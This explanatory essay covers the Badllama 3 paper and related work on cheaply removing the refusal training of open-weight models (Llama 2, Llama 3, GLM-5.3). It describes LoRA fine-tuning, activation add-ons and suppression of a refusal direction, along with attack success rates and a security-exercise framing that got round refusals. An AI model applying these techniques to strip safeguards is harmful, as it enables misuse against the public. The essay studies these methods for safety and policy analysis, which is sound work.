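# Badllama 3: how cheaply Llama 3's safety training was removed, and what it means for open-weight AI

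## What is Badllama 3, and what did it follow?

*Badllama 3*, a short research paper by Dmitrii Volkov of Palisade Research, appeared on 1 July 2024. It is about Llama 3, a family of language models that Meta trained to refuse harmful requests and released for anyone to download. Volkov reported that anyone with a copy could undo that training in minutes, for less than $2.50 in rented computing, and end up with a model that did about as well as the original on standard tests of ability.

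Palisade Research is a nonprofit that studies dangerous uses of AI and tries to make policymakers notice them. An early hiring notice promised "concrete demonstrations of dangerous capabilities". The group's later self-description, *About Palisade*, adds the aim of slowing potentially dangerous research and lists Badllama 3 among its projects. Volkov was leading the group's research by March 2025, when he gave the talk *High Integrity Research Practices at Palisade* (2025). So the paper is a demonstration by people who already had a view about what it demonstrates, which doesn't make the measurements wrong but is useful to know when reading the conclusions.

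The finding also had a history. Palisade's researchers had done much the same to Llama 2 the year before.

### Weights, base models and chat models

A language model is a long list of numbers called weights. A computer turns text into numbers, multiplies them by the weights in layer after layer, and gets a probability for each possible next fragment of text. A model with "70B" in its name has 70 billion weights. Anyone who can change the weights can change what the model does.

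With a closed model, the company keeps the weights on its own machines and can screen what users send in and what they get back. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run them on their own hardware and alter them. *BadLlama* (Gade, Lermen and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that users can then run a copy without the screening, so the only safeguard left is whatever the developer has trained into the weights.

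Developers build a chat model in two stages. In pretraining, they train it to predict what comes next in an enormous amount of text. The resulting base model is good at continuing text but does not reliably answer questions or decline to answer them. In fine-tuning, they train the base model on a much smaller set of examples so that it behaves like an assistant. Safety fine-tuning is the part of this stage that teaches it to refuse harmful requests.

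The stages differ greatly in cost. Meta spent 368,640 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) pretraining the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2. Gade and colleagues estimated the cost at about $553,000, based on a price of $1.50 per GPU-hour.

### How Meta taught Llama 2-Chat to refuse

Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, describe Meta's process in unusual detail. Annotators first wrote prompts along with good answers to them, and the team fine-tuned the base model on 27,540 of these. Then came reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People looked at two answers to the same prompt and picked the better one, more than 1.4 million times over, and Meta used their choices to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score. The training works by keeping this quantity small:

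loss = −log σ(score of the chosen answer − score of the rejected answer)

Here σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss is about 0.69 when the reward model gives both answers the same score, and drops to about 0.13 when it scores the chosen answer two points higher. Once the scores match human choices well enough, the developers can train the chat model towards high-scoring answers without asking a person every time. Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because the two aims sometimes conflict.

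The safety work followed the same pattern. Annotators wrote prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour, along with a safe answer to each. After a few thousand of these, the team switched to RLHF with the safety reward model. The last step was what Meta calls context distillation. The team put a line such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" in front of an adversarial prompt, collected the more careful answer, and trained the model to give that answer without the line. They kept the new answer only where the safety reward model scored it above the old one.

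The safety training worked, at least against harmful prompts. An early version of the model wrote a scam email on request, but the final version declined and explained why. Human raters judged responses to about 2,000 adversarial prompts and found fewer safety violations than in the competing open models, though Touvron and colleagues caution that their content standards probably favoured their own model.

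None of this deleted anything the model had learned in pretraining. Meta had chosen not to filter the pretraining text aggressively, partly to keep the base model useful for tasks like detecting hate speech. It also released the base models alongside the chat models, with advice to add safety measures before deploying them. Anyone could therefore download a version of Llama 2 with no refusal training from the first day, though it was less convenient to use than the chat version.

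### Low-rank adaptation

Fine-tuning replaces a table of weights inside a model, W, with W plus some change. In ordinary fine-tuning, the change has as many entries as W, and the computer has to keep several running figures for each entry, which takes a lot of memory for a large model.

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, found a way round this that has since become standard: low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. They leave W fixed and write the change as the product of two thin tables, so that the new weights are

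W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank, r, is much smaller than d or k. Training adjusts only A and B. B starts as all zeros, so BA is also zero and the model is unchanged when training begins.

If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million entries. A rank-8 add-on, the size that *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses as its example, has 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 entries, or one for every 256 in W.

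In exchange for the saving, the correction can respond to only eight features of the input at each table. The input to W is a list of 4,096 numbers, which A reduces to eight and B expands back to 4,096. Hu and colleagues still found that this method matched or beat full fine-tuning on the models they tried. On GPT-3, where the full rank was 12,288, a rank of one or two could be enough. They hypothesize that adapting a trained model to a new task needs only a simple change, because most of what the task requires is already in the model.

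Training only the add-on mainly saves memory. When Hu and colleagues cut the number of trained weights in GPT-3 by a factor of 10,000, memory use fell from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, but training sped up by only about 25% because every training example still had to pass through the full model. The frozen weights still take up memory, but storing them at lower precision reduces this enough to train a 70-billion-weight model on a single GPU. The add-on is a small separate file, which its maker can share with anyone who already has the model.

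There is nothing about safety in any of this. Developers use LoRA every day to adapt models to perfectly dull tasks.

### From unRLHF to Badllama 3

The series began in the summer of 2023, before Llama 2 existed. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, was mentoring Pranav Gade and Simon Lermen in MATS, a fellowship that pairs junior AI safety researchers with senior ones. Ladish recalled in an April 2024 podcast interview, AXRP's *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish*, that most people at the time would have guessed that safety fine-tuning was cheap to reverse, but nobody had tested it as far as he knew.

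*unRLHF*, a blog post of 12 October (Gade, Ladish and Lermen, 2023), describes the first attempt. Gade took Alpaca, a Stanford model built on the original Llama, and trained it to behave like a base model again. This cost about $50, but the results were brittle, and the model often repeated itself or rambled. On 18 July, Meta released Llama 2. The team had expected only the chat versions, but Meta also released the base models for free, which left little reason to recreate one. Gade then set out to remove the chat model's refusals while keeping its helpfulness, which cost about $160. The resulting model is also more useful to a misuser than a base model, because Meta has already done the laborious work of making the chat model follow instructions.

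The BadLlama paper, which Gade and colleagues posted on 31 October 2023, gives the full account of this experiment on Llama 2-Chat 13B and puts the cost at "less than $200". They tested the altered model on AdvBench, an existing set of 520 harmful instructions. Refusals fell from 99% with the original model to 2% with the altered one. They found AdvBench repetitive (24 of its prompts are variations on how to build a bomb), so they wrote their own set, RefusalBench, with 783 questions in seven categories of misuse. Three contractors judged whether each answer was a refusal, without knowing which model had written it. The altered model complied with about 99.5% of requests in most categories and 90% in hate speech. It did slightly worse than the original on most benchmarks of general ability.

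Accounts differ on how BadLlama was trained. Volkov later described it as low-rank fine-tuning, but Gade and colleagues wrote that they stayed under $200 without using a low-rank method, and Ladish also says that ordinary fine-tuning came first and LoRA later. If they are right, some of the fall in cost between BadLlama and Badllama 3 comes from switching to LoRA, which had been around since 2021.

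LoRA made it practical to remove the safety training from the largest Llama 2. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) again spent less than $200, using one GPU. Their fine-tuned model refused 3 of the 783 RefusalBench questions, compared with 618 for the original 70B model. Its scores on two tests of general ability were essentially unchanged, rising by a point each.

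The figure of 618 may be too low, because Lermen and colleagues counted refusals by searching the answers for stock phrases like "I cannot fulfill your request", which misses refusals in unusual words. Their revised version of May 2024 gives 744 refusals for the original model and 5 for the altered one. The higher baseline looks more believable, since the contractors who read the 13B model's answers had found that it refused almost everything. The original model's safety training was also easier to get around than either number suggests. On AdvBench, a simple prompting trick, with no fine-tuning, got its refusals down to somewhere between a third and a half. But the altered model hardly ever refused by any count.

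Other groups found similar results at about the same time. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024) reported in a policy brief that fine-tuning on a handful of harmful examples made both Llama-2-Chat and ChatGPT-3.5 answer most harmful prompts. ChatGPT-3.5 is a closed model whose weights had never left the company, but customers could fine-tune it, and that was enough to remove most of its refusals. Even fine-tuning on harmless data could weaken the refusals.

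Badllama 3 began as Volkov's four-week project for BlueDot's March 2024 AI Alignment course, and BlueDot named it a runner-up for a research prize. The stated aim was to update the BadLlama result for Llama 3 and make it far cheaper. Volkov calls the paper "the third in our Badllama series", after the 13B paper and the 70B paper. Volkov highlights an appendix to the 70B paper in which Lermen and colleagues repeat the exercise on Mixtral, another open-weight model, in tens of minutes.

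### Why refusals come off so easily

Meta spent months training Llama 2-Chat to refuse harmful requests, and one or two people undid that training over a summer. Ladish explains in the AXRP interview that the base model has learned a lot of harmful material from the internet, and that safety fine-tuning trains the model not to output this material but doesn't remove it. Fine-tuning on a few examples of the opposite behavior is then enough to make the model produce it again.

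The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that if refusal is such a thin layer on top of everything else, it should be easy to add as well as to remove. Ladish replied that the layer may be thin but has to cover a very large surface. For instance, models that refuse a question in English have answered it in another language. Ladish admitted to having no good mechanistic understanding of this.

Meta's own data suggest another reason why removing refusals seems to take so little training. A model that is taught to refuse has to learn when to refuse, which is difficult. Touvron and colleagues put together 210 harmless prompts that merely look dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", which is a sweet. The more safety data they used, the more often the model wrongly refused such prompts. Someone removing refusals wants the model to say yes to everything, which is much simpler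 to learn. This is an inference from Meta's results, and neither team tested it.

### What the authors kept back

Gade and colleagues published their results in 2023 but did not release the altered weights, the training data or the method. Lermen and colleagues did the same that year and gave the fullest reasons. To guard against direct misuse, they shared the weights with no one outside the research group. They also left out the dataset and the exact procedure so that the work would be harder to copy, reasoning that the basic idea, the cost and the results were enough to make the point. They conceded that the paper might still inspire imitators.

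The secrecy may not have protected much, as they partly acknowledged. While they were working, other people had already released versions of Llama 2 that would answer nearly anything, mostly by training the base model to follow instructions without training it to refuse. By April 2024, Ladish was more open about the method. Ladish told Filan that the vagueness had been "a little intentional at the time", but that talking about it now felt "pretty chill" because many others had done the same thing and shown other ways to do it. Ladish then outlined the general approach on air.

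Volkov was more open about technique in Badllama 3, naming and comparing the methods. But the training data came from the two earlier papers, and Volkov kept it private. Outsiders can therefore check the general claim, as several groups have in effect done, but cannot rerun the exact experiment from the paper alone.

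## What did the experiments measure, and how strong are the results?

Because the training data is private, the case for Badllama 3 rests on Volkov's published scores. Some measure how often the altered models comply with harmful requests, and the rest measure how much ability the models keep. The evidence on compliance is much stronger than the evidence on ability.

### The set-up

Volkov compared three ways of removing refusals from the versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. The standard method, LoRA, trains a small add-on while the model's own weights stay frozen, here stored at low precision. A newer method also trains a small add-on, but one that adjusts the numbers passing through the model as it processes text. The third edits the weights, without training, to suppress an internal pattern linked to refusing.

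Volkov used *HarmBench* instead of the RefusalBench questions from the 2023 papers. HarmBench is public, so anyone can put the same requests to another model. It contains 510 requests that most people would not want a public model to fulfil (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024). Volkov left out the 110 that come with an image because the altered models handle only text.

The main measure is the attack success rate, or ASR:

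ASR = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N) / N

N is the number of prompts, and each c is 1 if the model tries to do what the prompt asks and 0 if it doesn't. The "attack" in the name usually means a cleverly worded prompt, but here it means the change to the weights.

A second language model sets each c to 1 or 0. Mazeika and colleagues trained it and found that it agreed with human judges about 93% of the time. An answer still counts even if it includes warnings or its code has errors. Vague or very short answers don't count, nor do answers that only discuss the request. Agreement of about 93% is enough to detect a model that has stopped refusing, but not to distinguish two methods whose scores are a couple of percentage points apart.

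### Time and cost

The standard method took 5 minutes on the 8B model, for under $0.50 of rented computing, and 45 minutes on the 70B model, for under $2.50. The newer methods took one minute and 30 minutes, which are the times given in the paper's abstract. Volkov describes them as three to five times faster, which fits the fivefold speed-up on the 8B model but not the 1.5-fold speed-up on the 70B model. The difference hardly matters in practice, because almost anyone can already afford the slower method.

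Volkov also says, on weaker evidence, that the compute needed to remove safety training fell from hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022 to tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. Volkov extrapolated the 2022 figure from Alpaca, whose makers spent 24 GPU-hours teaching a 7-billion-weight model to follow instructions. Scaling this up to 65 billion weights gave a little over 200 GPU-hours. But Alpaca came out in 2023, and its makers were not removing safety training. The 2023 figure comes from private communication with the BadLlama team.

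Another problem with the trend is that Volkov compares models of similar ability, so a 65B model at the start of the period is compared with an 8B model at the end. A good part of the saving therefore comes from improvements in small models, and would have happened even if nobody had found a better way to remove refusals.

### Harmful requests, before and after

These are the results for the 8B model with the standard method:

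| Category | Prompts | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | 56 | 3.57% | 96.43% |
| Cybercrime | 67 | 17.91% | 86.57% |
| Harassment and bullying | 25 | 0% | 96.00% |
| General harm | 22 | 13.64% | 86.36% |
| Other illegal activity | 65 | 3.08% | 95.38% |
| Misinformation | 65 | 23.08% | 96.92% |
| Copyright | 100 | 27.00% | 17.00% |

Excluding copyright prompts, the percentages work out to 34 of 300 attempts that succeeded on the 8B model before fine-tuning and 280 after, and to 64 before and 290 after on the 70B model. Luck and classifier errors could not plausibly explain changes this large. HarmBench was not used in the fine-tuning, so Volkov did not need to hold back any prompts for a separate test.

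Of HarmBench's 300 text prompts, not counting those about copyright, 200 stand alone and 100 come with a passage of context, such as a profile of the person to deceive. Volkov wrote that the contextual prompts would have to wait for future work, but the results seem to include them. The percentages match whole numbers of prompts at the category sizes that *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) lists for all 300. For example, 17.91% is 12 out of 67.

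If they are, the results are more interesting, because contextual requests are harder to replace with a web search. In a small trial, one of HarmBench's makers could find answers online to half of 20 sampled AdvBench requests and to none of 20 contextual ones. The added context might also explain why the untouched 70B model already attempted 39% of the cybercrime prompts and 40% of the misinformation prompts, since Mazeika and colleagues found that models in general were considerably more compliant when a request came with context.

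Volkov claims "constant jailbreaking performance" at falling cost in the abstract. This holds for the 8B model, where the three methods produced 280, 281 and 282 attempts out of 300. For the 70B model, the standard method produced 290, the training-free edit 282 and the newer add-on only 260. The newer add-on's shortfall is too large to attribute to chance, so it was somewhat less effective at the larger size. Comparisons within a single category are mostly worthless, because one prompt can change the harassment score by four percentage points.

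The copyright results go in the opposite direction because Mazeika and colleagues scored that category differently from the others. It is hard to tell a failed attempt to recite a song's lyrics from a new song in the same style, so for these prompts they check whether the protected text appears in the answer. A model that complies but gets the words wrong scores nothing, so the result depends on what the model has memorized as well as on whether it complies. Volkov kept copyright out of the main chart for this reason.

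With only 100 prompts, the fall from 27% to 17% could be due to chance, but the newer add-on cut the 8B model's score from 27% to 2% and the 70B model's from 33% to 1%. Removing refusals should not by itself make a model recite lyrics less often. More likely, the add-on damaged the models' recall of exact wording or changed the length or style of their answers.

### Did the altered models lose any ability?

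Volkov tested this with short versions of six standard benchmarks. One covers school science, two cover common sense, and one covers popular misconceptions. The other two are MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in 57 subjects, and GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems that take several steps to solve.

With the standard method, the 8B model's MMLU score fell from 58.04 to 57.47, a negligible change. Its GSM8K score fell from 75.95 to 67.64, and it is debatable whether that 8.3-point drop is "minimal" or a real loss.

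The short versions have 100 questions each. If they were a random sample, the standard error of a score p would be

√(p(1 − p) / 100)

which comes to 4.3 points for the original model and 4.7 for the altered one. For the difference between them it is √(4.3² + 4.7²), or about 6.3 points. The drop is 1.3 times that, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in one direction or the other, about one time in five.

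This calculation overstates how easily chance could produce the difference, because both models answered the same 100 questions and some of the luck cancels out. How much cancels depends on how many questions only one of the models got right, which Volkov did not report. Suppose the altered model got 10 questions wrong that the original had got right, and 2 right that the original had got wrong. An imbalance at least that large would come up by luck about 4% of the time. If it lost 19 and gained 11, which is also a net loss of 8, the probability would be about 20%.

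The questions were not sampled at random. Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, chose them because models' answers to them predict the full test score unusually well. Their estimates were off by about 2 points on average, and on MMLU almost never by more than 4. If that accuracy holds for GSM8K and for models altered in this way, chance would rarely produce a gap of 8 points. However, the altered 8B model gained 4.5 points on one of the common-sense tests, probably by chance, since removing refusals should not improve common sense.

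Fine-tuning probably made the models modestly worse at multi-step problems, and the pattern across models is stronger evidence of this than any one score. Both add-on methods lowered GSM8K scores at both sizes, by between 4.6 and 8.3 points. The training-free edit lowered the score by 4.5 points for the 8B model and raised it by 0.9 for the 70B. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, likewise found that the training-free edit did less damage than fine-tuning to the quality of answers to harmless questions. The altered 70B model still scored about 87% on GSM8K, far above the untouched 8B model.

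### Attempts and useful answers

A high attack success rate (ASR) shows that a model responds to harmful requests instead of refusing them, but not that its answers are good. In the AXRP interview, Ladish said that the altered Llama 2 would answer any question but was "just not that smart". Volkov's ability tests don't measure the quality of harmful answers, because they contain only harmless questions.

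Checking harmful answers directly is awkward, since it takes an expert to tell whether instructions for a weapon would work. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, found a neat way round this. They taught models to refuse maths problems, broke down the refusals with eight kinds of attack, and marked the answers. They define the "jailbreak tax" as the share of the original accuracy that goes missing:

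tax = (accuracy before − accuracy after the attack) / accuracy before

A model whose score falls from 90% to 45% has a tax of 50%. The tax was almost zero for some attacks and up to 92% for others, even though they were about as good at getting the model to answer. They would have looked equally dangerous if judged by attack success rate (ASR) alone.

The attacks with the largest losses rewrite the request heavily, often through a second model, and this may garble the maths. Someone who has changed the weights can ask in plain words, so the worst figures probably don't carry over to Badllama 3. By the same formula, its drop on GSM8K would be a tax of about 11%, though the comparison is rough because the original Llama 3 never refused those problems.

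Dombrowski and colleagues, of the research organisation FAR.AI, come closer to measuring what a misuser would get. They worked with Llama 3 models from 1 billion to 405 billion weights, and with another open-weight family, Qwen-2.5. They measured how often each model complied with open-ended questions about biological, chemical and computer attacks. Separately, they measured its knowledge of those fields with multiple-choice questions that are harmless in themselves. Then they multiplied the two:

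effective dangerous capability = accuracy on the knowledge test × compliance rate

The score multiplies a model's accuracy on the knowledge questions by the share of dangerous requests it complies with. A model that gets 70% of the questions right scores 3.5% if it complies with 5% of dangerous requests, and 66.5% if it complies with 95%. Dombrowski and colleagues call the difference the safety gap, and they found that it widens as models get larger. Larger models know more, so their refusals were holding back more. The score is still a stand-in, as the researchers acknowledge. Picking the right option from four is much easier than guiding someone through a long and fiddly procedure, and a model guessing at random would get about a quarter of the answers right.

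Volkov's comparison has two other weaknesses. For the third method, other authors supplied the edited weights, so its scores are evidence of how such an edit affects a model, but not of how long the edit takes. Volkov also promised a fuller version of the paper for 12 August 2024, but it does not seem to have appeared. In January 2026, the paper's online record still held only the 1 July 2024 version, and Palisade's page about the paper linked to nothing newer.

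### Why removal costs so little

To put the minutes in context, Volkov estimates how long a single GPU would take to train Llama 65B, the largest of the original Llama models. Meta trained it on 1.4 trillion fragments of text, and a GPU gets through about 380 of them a second:

1.4 × 10¹² / 380 ≈ 3.7 × 10⁹ seconds ≈ 116 years

Training the model took more than a million times as much GPU time as the 45 minutes needed to remove its refusals. That comparison is slightly unfair, because nearly all of the training time goes into learning language and facts, which someone removing refusals wants to keep. It would be fairer to compare against the cost of the safety training itself. Much of that cost was human labour, judging by the more than a million human preference comparisons behind Llama 2-Chat.

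If Ladish is right that safety fine-tuning leaves the model's knowledge in place, an attacker's examples should make the model dangerous on every subject by switching off a general habit of refusing, rather than only on the subjects they cover, as they would by teaching it new material. In the interview, Filan asked whether someone who knows how to be rude but not how to build a bomb could train a model on rudeness and then ask it about bombs. Ladish was confident that this would work, and said that the altered Llama 2 readily discussed subjects that its fine-tuning data never mentioned. Ladish guessed that the attacker's fine-tuning disables something and adds nothing. Volkov's results fit this, since the models complied with nearly all the requests in a test that wasn't used in their training. But the training data is private, so we can't tell how far its subjects overlapped with the test's.

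Researchers have since looked inside models for what gets disabled when safety training is removed. While a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, and a "direction" is a particular pattern across that list, which can be strong or weak. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that one such pattern largely controlled refusal in each chat model tested. When the researchers suppressed it, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests began to answer them. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests too. Volkov's third method comes from this finding. The safety training was shallow in the sense that months of work depended heavily on one pattern that a person with the weights can find and suppress.

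A later paper, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), complicates this picture by finding a different direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. Safety refusals resemble one another more than they resemble other kinds, such as refusals because the model lacks an ability. All 11 kinds share a common core, though, and steering a model along any of these directions has much the same effect on how often it refuses. Suppressing one direction leaves other components of refusal in place. That might be why the edited 70B model still failed to comply with a fifth of the harassment prompts, although that was only five of 25.

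Filan also asked why refusal should be hard to instil if it is so easy to remove. *Minionese* (2026), a study of how safety training holds up across languages, summarises the most useful result for that question. In 2025, Zhao and colleagues found separate directions inside models for recognising harm and for refusing. Even when a jailbreak stopped a model from refusing, the internal signal that the request was harmful could remain.

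This would partly explain the asymmetry. Developers have to train the model to recognize harmful requests, over the large surface that Ladish described, and to refuse them. An attacker only has to break the link between recognition and refusal, and the altered model may still recognize that a request is harmful.

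## Is cheap removal of safeguards a reason not to release weights?

In 2023, Lermen and colleagues concluded from their fine-tuning results that "if you can't limit the behavior, you need to limit the distribution". They asked Meta to reconsider publishing the weights of its powerful models.

The argument against release starts from the finding that anyone with the weights can cheaply remove the safeguards. Developers can't undo a release, because other people keep copies, so the safeguards would have to withstand every future removal method as well as today's. Models also keep getting more capable. Llama 2 could write offensive text, but a later model might help someone make a biological weapon. On this argument, developers should therefore not release the weights of such models. Lermen and colleagues saw large benefits in openness, chiefly for safety research, but thought the harm from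 future releases would outweigh them.

Badllama 3 makes a smaller claim. Volkov wrote that releasing weights "compromises safety", and the experiments support only the first step of the argument, that safeguards are cheap to remove. The second step, that release is permanent, is hard to dispute, and the third is a forecast. The conclusion also depends on whether releasing a model does more harm than withholding it, which is what most of the dispute is about. Lermen and colleagues judged this but did not measure it.

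### What Meta's refusals were for

One commenter on the unRLHF post complained that the researchers were faulting Meta's model for failing at something Meta had never designed it to do. Meta had also released the base models, which had no refusal training, so the commenter reasoned that it could hardly have been trying to stop people from modifying the chat versions. On this view, the refusal training gave ordinary users a well-behaved chat model by default, and technical users could do as they liked.

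One of the post's authors replied that Meta had held back a 34-billion-weight version because it fell short of the company's safety standards. The reader thought this showed only that Meta cared how its chat models behaved as released, since a company worried about people removing the safeguards would at least have tested for that.

The reader was probably right about Meta's intentions. But if the refusals were never meant to stop someone determined to misuse the model, Meta can't count them as protection against that person. The decision to release the weights then has to depend on what the model can do without refusals, and it makes little difference whether removing them costs $2.50 or $2,500.

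Some developers of open models now accept this. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) was written for Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.ai, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its leading models. It proposes judging a closed model with its refusals and monitoring in place, but judging an open-weight model by the most that a skilled, well-funded team could get it to do through fine-tuning. A level of ability that is tolerable in a closed model could therefore be too dangerous to release openly.

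### Closed models with a fine-tuning service

Keeping a model's weights private does not protect its refusals if customers can pay to fine-tune it. Peter Henderson and other researchers removed ChatGPT-3.5's refusals through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. In Stanford HAI's *Can Foundation Models Be Safe When Adversaries Can Customize Them?* (2023), Henderson puts the price at 20 cents, using ten harmful examples. Removing Llama-2-Chat's refusals took about the same money and effort. Henderson concluded that a closed model with a fine-tuning service carries risks closer to those of an open one, and that policymakers should look at how a company offers a model instead of sorting models into open and closed.

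This is a good objection to the view that closed models are safe, but it doesn't make open and closed models equivalent, because OpenAI could respond to Henderson's result. A company that runs the model itself can screen the training examples, watch for abuse, ban a customer or withdraw the service. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer permanently loses these options once the weights are released.

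### Marginal risk

Critics of papers like Badllama 3 often ask whether the model tells a misuser anything that a search engine wouldn't. The general form of this question is about marginal risk:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

The second term is never zero, since people already have search engines, textbooks and older models. Ladish accepted this test in the AXRP interview, saying there is basically no difference if something takes five seconds to find on Google and two seconds to get from Llama. To measure marginal risk, researchers would give one group of people the usual resources, give another group the model as well, and see how much further the second group gets. Badllama 3 contains no such test. Volkov compared altered models with unaltered ones, which shows how much the refusals blocked but not how much of that was available elsewhere.

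Ladish expected the answer to differ by field. Few people want to commit bioterrorism, and Ladish thought the main bottleneck was a shortage of people with both the motive and the ability. A model might multiply the number of capable people by ten, but the effect could be large or negligible, depending on how many of them have the motive. The effect on ransomware is easier to predict. Criminals already make a living from it, so they will use AI wherever it helps, and the uncertainty is mostly about scale.

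Meta used much the same test in its public case for openness. In July 2024, the month Badllama 3 appeared, Mark Zuckerberg argued in an open letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, that the starting point should be whether a model enables more harm than information anyone can quickly find through a search engine. He also argued that open release keeps power from concentrating in a few companies. The same month, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised the government to monitor open-weight models for risks but not to restrict them for now. Meta does not seem to have replied publicly to Badllama 3.

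The weakness of comparing each release with what is already available is that every release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose five releases in a row each increase the expected harm by a tenth. Each increase looks modest, but together they raise the expected harm by 61% (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61). Tse and colleagues recognize this problem and recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative trend.

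Ladish objected that such analyses usually leave out artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Someone might eventually build such a system on open weights, and Ladish called this the most important part of the question. Tse and colleagues deliberately leave out loss of control because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does. They may be right about the evidence, but Ladish was worried about systems that did not exist yet, for which evidence could come only after the weights were public.

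### What would be lost by withholding weights

Withholding weights also has drawbacks. An organisation with confidential records can run an open-weight model on its own machines and send nothing to the developer, who can't later change the model or take it away. People who speak languages that the big companies neglect can adapt the model to those languages. Outside researchers can check a developer's claims about its model, and smaller companies and poorer countries can build on work they could not have paid for.

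Tse and colleagues list most of these benefits, and Z.ai has an obvious commercial interest in promoting them. AISI, which has no model to sell, agrees with much of the list and says that some of its safety research needs access to weights. The discovery that one internal pattern largely controls refusal also required that access, as did Badllama 3.

Tse and colleagues suggest giving vetted researchers access or letting approved users download the weights, which they think would preserve many of the benefits of open release. That seems right for outside scrutiny but is less convincing for spreading power, since the developer would still choose who gets the model.

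### How far behind are the open models?

Evidence on marginal risk was much better by 2026 than in 2024, at least for hacking, where researchers can measure how far a model gets in attacking a simulated network. AISI tested leading open-weight models on 70 short tasks and several longer simulated attacks, including one with 32 steps and about 20 machines that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier, and about as well on the 32-step attack as one from nearly seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap between open and closed models had been six to ten months.

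The simulated networks had no active defenders, so these results don't show that GLM-5.2 could break into a well-protected company. They are more reliable as a comparison between models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) similarly judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability to be about equal to that of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February. Z.ai announced a successor, GLM-5.3, in August. Barry estimates in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind, using an index compiled by the research group Epoch AI.

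AISI sensibly treats the gap between open and closed models as time for defenders to prepare. But an open model's marginal risk depends on what attackers could use instead, not on how far it trails the closed frontier. If companies reserve their best hacking models for vetted customers, most attackers are left with the previous open model or a weaker closed one they have jailbroken. A new open model could be months behind the frontier and still be much better than what they have.

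### The case of GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 looks like such a step. Z.ai trained it to find security flaws by having it practise in controlled environments. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company thought the model was capable enough to justify delaying the release of its weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Selected security partners got access first.

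A month after the weights came out, Anthropic published its own tests. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, compared the model with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier and offered only to trusted defenders because of its hacking ability. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, a blog post about the report, gives the main figures. One test asked the models to turn a known bug in the Chrome browser into a complete working attack. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, or 12.2% against 13.7%. If the attempts were independent, the standard error of that difference would be

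√(0.122 × 0.878 / 410 + 0.137 × 0.863 / 410) ≈ 0.023

or 2.3 percentage points. The gap is only 1.5 points, so this test can't tell the two models apart.

On a second set of 100 tasks, which involved taking control of open-source programs, GLM-5.2 scored zero, GLM-5.3 scored 4% and Mythos Preview scored 6%. For an attacker who relies on open models, the relevant change is the rise from zero to 4%, which took less than three months.

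Anthropic has a commercial interest in these findings, since it sells access to closed models and GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor. CAISI's results were less favorable to GLM-5.3. According to Vonk, CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model yet for hacking but put it about four months behind the best US models. On the Chrome test, GLM-5.3 scored 61.1%, against 100% for the best US score. CAISI took the best of three attempts and gave credit for partial success, while Anthropic counted only complete attacks, so CAISI's percentages aren't comparable with Anthropic's. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that in a third set of tests, run by the security company Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. The testers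 disagree about how close GLM-5.3 is to the frontier, but all found it strong for an open model.

The safeguards did little to offset this. Anthropic ran simulated tests in which GLM-5.3 should have refused to attack, with 50 runs for each method of getting round the refusals. The model complied in 64% of runs when told it was in a security exercise, and in every run once Anthropic had edited the refusals out of its weights. Fasano and colleagues report that the same three methods failed against Claude models with their safeguards on, though two of them need access that Anthropic doesn't give its customers.

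### Does "minutes on one GPU" hold for larger models?

Volkov removed the safety training from a Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights in 45 minutes, for less than $2.50. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a 2026 news item from DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic's researchers spent about 2,200 GPU-hours removing GLM-5.3's refusals, at a cost Vonk puts at roughly $4,400. They estimated that an experienced team could do it in about 600 GPU-hours, for $1,200. Afterwards, the model refused between 2% and 12% of clearly harmful requests, down from more than 90%, and did no worse on science questions.

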